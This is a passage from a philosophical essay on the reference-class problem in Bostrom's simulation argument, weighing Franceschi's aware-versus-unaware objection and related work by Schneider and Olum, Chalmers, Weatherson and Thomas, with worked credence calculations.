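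His reassuring version leaves out the 9 million unaware people instead, and this does change the answer. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, explain why we can't leave out people whose experiences are just like our own. They argue that a reference class must include at least all the observers you can't distinguish from yourself, since you could be any of them. Suppose you know that tonight, while you sleep, somebody will copy your brain state into 100 computer simulations. When you wake, you should think the odds are 100 to 1 that you are a copy. Now suppose there are a thousand more copies, who each wake in front of a sign saying that they are simulated. If you wake and see no sign, the odds are still 100 to 1. You could have left out the thousand from the start, because the sign distinguishes them from you, but you can't leave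 out the hundred, because you could be one of them.

Bostrom's unaware simulated humans needn't be exact duplicates of anybody, so the example doesn't show how much wider the class should be. It's unclear what belongs even in the minimum class. Schneider and Olum ask whether a computer that does every calculation twice, for reliability, contains one observer or two. They also can't find a clear reason to exclude a magnetic tape that only stores the successive states of a simulated brain. It is hard to decide whom to count, but that doesn't make the aware and unaware kinds equally good choices of reference class.

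The table also shows that Franceschi was right in his note to treat a mixed population like one with only unaware people, and that adding aware people to the class doesn't make the conclusion reassuring. The conclusion becomes reassuring only if aware people replace unaware ones, perhaps because the simulators have limited computing power and prefer to use it for people who know the truth. If the simulators had told all but 100,000 of the 9 million unaware people that they were simulated, your credence that you're simulated would be 9% instead of 90%.

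### Which simulations would anyone run?

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how many unaware simulated humans there are compared with real ones. Its second proposition already allows for there being very few. In his reply to Brueckner, Bostrom describes this as "a strong convergence" among technologically mature civilisations, nearly all of which lose interest in ancestor-simulations. Franceschi suggests that posthumans would think it wrong to deceive the people they create, which is a possible reason for such a convergence. If it is a good reason, the second proposition is true and Bostrom's conclusion still stands.

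The convergence would have to be very strong. Even if 999 in 1,000 posthuman civilisations banned simulating humans who don't know they are simulated, a billion ancestor-simulations run by the remaining one would average a million simulated histories per posthuman civilisation.

The purpose of an ancestor-simulation also gives a reason to prefer unaware simulated humans, a reason Franceschi could not find in the argument. Most people in the history it reproduces have believed they were ordinary humans. If the simulated people all knew they were simulated, they would soon think and act differently from the people they were meant to reproduce. Harris makes a similar point in a note, saying that simulators might want to leave evidence of the simulation inside it to discourage the inhabitants from running their own, but that this would change how the inhabitants behaved and make the simulation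 less valuable.

Harris's main argument gives a different reason to accept the second proposition. Simulated people may create simulations, whose inhabitants create more, until the underlying computers can't support them all. The people who control those computers might also shut a simulation down to prevent this. Any civilisation that may itself be simulated therefore has a selfish reason not to create conscious simulated people, whether or not it would tell them the truth. This reason too would have to persuade almost every civilisation that could run the simulations.

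The anonymous referee complained that Franceschi had changed the problem. Whether he did depends on what the argument's structure requires. Besides the brains in vats that Franceschi cited, Bostrom gives another example of the same structure in his FAQ, the "terraformation argument". Its conclusion is that either almost no civilisations become able to make planets habitable and seed them with life, or almost none choose to, or we almost certainly live on a planet that somebody prepared in this way. Bostrom says this is precisely analogous to the simulation argument only if we assume that civilisations can't directly detect whether somebody terraformed their planet.

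If every terraformed planet carried a builder's plaque, people on a planet without one would have no reason to think theirs was terraformed, however many terraformed planets there were. Simulated humans who know they are simulated are like people who can read the plaque. Franceschi's variation includes them, so it drops a condition that Bostrom's argument needs, which is that simulated humans can't tell they are simulated.

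### The books on your shelf

Franceschi has a better case if we ask which facts about ourselves we may use to exclude ourselves from a class. We have used the fact that we don't believe we are simulated, and it isn't obvious why we can't use the books on our shelves in the same way. Suppose our descendants run ancestor-simulations, but no record of your bookshelf survives and nobody in the simulations owns exactly the same books. Then you are not one of the simulated people. Anybody else with an unusual bookshelf could say the same, so the argument would hardly apply to anyone.

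Bostrom would answer that a fact counts only if it bears on whether you are simulated. Your belief that you are an ordinary human counts, because nearly all real humans believe this and a simulated human who knows they are simulated can't. The exact set of books on your shelf may have a probability of one in a trillion, but if it is just as improbable for an unaware simulated human as for a real one, it doesn't help you tell which you are.

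An example in Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* shows why we should also consider simulations that our descendants don't run. Suppose you press a red button and create a trillion simulated people who each experience pressing a green button. You know that you are not one of them. But somebody who pressed a green button might have created a trillion simulated people who experience pressing a red one, and you might be one of those. The colour is no evidence of whether you are simulated unless you have some reason to think that people who see red are more likely to be real. In the same way, your books may rule out a simulation run by our descendants without ruling out one run by somebody else.

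Chalmers also has a rule for choosing the class. He calls features of our experience "sim signs" if they suggest that we are simulated, and "nonsim signs" if they suggest that we are not. His reference class contains the beings whose experiences are roughly like ours and share all the major signs of both kinds, however much they differ from us otherwise. The rule excludes aware simulated humans, because they have a very obvious sim sign that we lack, but it includes people with different books. The rule is principled, though to apply it we have to know which features are signs.

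### Humans and sumans

Brian Weatherson, who wrote the Crooked Timber post about the narrowest reference class, doubts that Bostrom can separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he treats Bostrom's principle as an instance of a general rule that our credence in having a property should match the fraction of people who have it. The rule can't apply to every property, since you can be confident that you like spaghetti westerns even if few people do.

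It can't apply to every property we are unsure about, either. Weatherson imagines a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of people are simulated. She has spent the evening listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka and stubbing her toe, and she is confident that hardly anybody else has had an evening like it. He defines a "suman" as a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had one, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and so are more than 85% of people overall.

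If Rat applies the rule to both properties, she should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman. It follows that she should be at least 75% confident that she is both. Anyone who is both has not had the evening, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that she never had the evening she remembers.

The natural reply is that Rat's evening gives her evidence about whether she is a suman, so the rule doesn't apply to that property. Weatherson answers that no purely formal restriction can exclude "suman" without also excluding "simulated". Although we can define a suman in terms of humans and simulated people, we can just as well define a human in terms of sumans and non-sumans. He takes this technique from Nelson Goodman's work on artificial predicates such as "grue". Bostrom addressed this objection in his 2005 reply to Weatherson.

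Suppose that exactly nine people in ten are simulated and that evenings like Rat's are equally common among humans and simulated people. Her evening then leaves her credence that she is simulated at 90% but cuts her credence that she is a suman to 10%. She could stay 90% confident that she is a suman only if such evenings were 81 times as common among humans as among simulated people. That could be true of one kind of evening, but Weatherson could have defined "suman" using any kind. Every kind could be equally common in both groups, but not every kind could be 81 times as common among humans, because the proportions in each group must add up to 100%.

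So we could treat every kind of experience as neutral about being simulated, though not about being a suman, but this doesn't show that we should. Weatherson rightly points out that having no reason to think some evidence is more or less likely for simulated people is different from having a reason to think it is equally likely. Bostrom's junk-DNA case doesn't quite give us such a reason, because we know a good deal about how people come to carry a DNA sequence but almost nothing about what simulators would do. Still, if simulated people outnumbered real ones by 100,000 to one, our evidence would have to be 100,000 times as likely for a real person as for a simulated one to make the odds even.

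Weatherson has another argument for that result. Some philosophers think that our evidence includes the objects we perceive, as well as our experiences of them. On this view, a person who sees a dagger has evidence that a simulated person with the same experience lacks. According to *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024), Bostrom replied in 2005 that illusions are widespread in a world where most people are simulated, so people who know they are in such a world can't take their perceptions at face value. Chalmers supports this reply with the case of a zoo visitor who knows that nine in ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms. Even if the zebra in front of the visitor is real, the visitor should be 90% confident that it is a hologram.

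### Thomas's version of the argument

The reply about illusions assumes that we know most people are simulated, and it is hard to see how we could know this. Our evidence about computers comes from the world around us. If that world is a simulation, we may learn little from it about the simulators' world. Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom's argument requires us to doubt some of our ordinary evidence while trusting the rest, and sees no good reason to do so.

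In his FAQ, Bostrom answers a similar objection by considering both possibilities. If we are in a simulation, his third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing power is reliable and the original argument goes through. Thomas starts a new argument from the second possibility. You first assume that you are a real person and use your ordinary evidence to estimate how many simulated people there are for each real one. Thomas shows that the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as the expected number of simulated people per real person.

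Thomas illustrates this with an example. If you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one, so the expected ratio of simulated to real people is 10. Of 10 units of credence in being real, 9 go to being real in a world with no simulations and 1 to being real in a world with many. In the world with many, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as real, so being simulated gets 100 units, and the odds that you are simulated are 10 to 1.

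In Bostrom's argument, the principle implies that we are almost certainly simulated only if nearly all people are. In Thomas's version, a small chance of a very large number of simulations can be enough. The mere possibility that posthumans will prefer to make simulated humans who know they are simulated is therefore less reassuring, because there would still be some chance that they make vast numbers who don't know.

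Thomas calls the reference class "entirely a matter of stipulation", but not every class will work. The class must be wide enough for simulated people to outnumber real ones in it, and narrow enough that little of our remaining evidence bears on whether we are simulated. If we define the class by everything we know, no evidence remains, but the class may contain hardly any simulated people. If we include most people who have ever lived, the class may contain plenty of simulated people, but we must still take into account much of what we know about ourselves. Thomas provisionally uses people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

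It is sometimes hard to meet both requirements. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save a great deal of effort by simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest only look vast and old. If we define the class by the universe's real age and size, few simulated people belong to it. If we don't, the class leaves out evidence that we are real. Thomas suggests that perhaps we know only how the universe appears, but admits to having no compelling argument for this. Here the choice of class raises an unsettled question about what our evidence is.

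### Why the doomsday argument needs a stronger premise

Other arguments about observers don't allow such freedom. Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) defends the self-sampling assumption, which Schneider and Olum quote as the rule that one should reason "as if one were a random sample" from all the observers in one's reference class. Under this rule, different classes can give contradictory results. Bostrom gives no simple formula for choosing among them, but he argues against both a class of all observers and a class of only those whose experiences exactly match one's own. The narrower class causes trouble in a universe so large that every possible observation is made by someone. To test a theory there, we have to ask which observations it makes typical, and we can't do this with a class whose members all observe the same thing.

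Bostrom anticipated that readers might confuse his bland principle with the premise of the doomsday argument. He calls the doomsday premise "much stronger and more controversial", because it requires us to reason as if we were a random sample of everybody who will ever live, even though we know we live in the early 21st century. With the bland principle, we take the population as given and divide our credence among the people we could still be, whereas in the doomsday argument we infer the population's size from our place in it.

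Chalmers draws the same contrast using an argument that ants are probably not conscious. If they were, the great majority of conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, so we should expect to be ants, but we aren't. That argument works only if we should expect to be typical conscious beings, which Chalmers finds far from obvious. The simulation argument doesn't need this assumption because it compares us only with beings whose experiences are like ours.

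This is why Franceschi's method matters more for the doomsday argument, where the choice between our subspecies and a wider class can change the answer. The choice of class could also change the answer in the simulation argument if we added the stronger premise, but the result would not be reassuring. Suppose that there are 1 million real humans, and that simulators are equally likely to have made 9 million unaware people and no aware ones, or 90 million aware people and no unaware ones. If we leave the aware people out of the class, the two possibilities stay equally likely for someone who isn't aware. That person's credence that they are simulated is half of 90%, or 45%.

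Suppose you instead include the aware people and reason as a random sample of everybody. Only one person in 91 would believe that they were an ordinary human if the simulators made only aware people, but everybody would if they made only unaware people. Your belief that you are an ordinary human is therefore strong evidence that they made the unaware kind, and your credence that you are simulated rises to about 89%.
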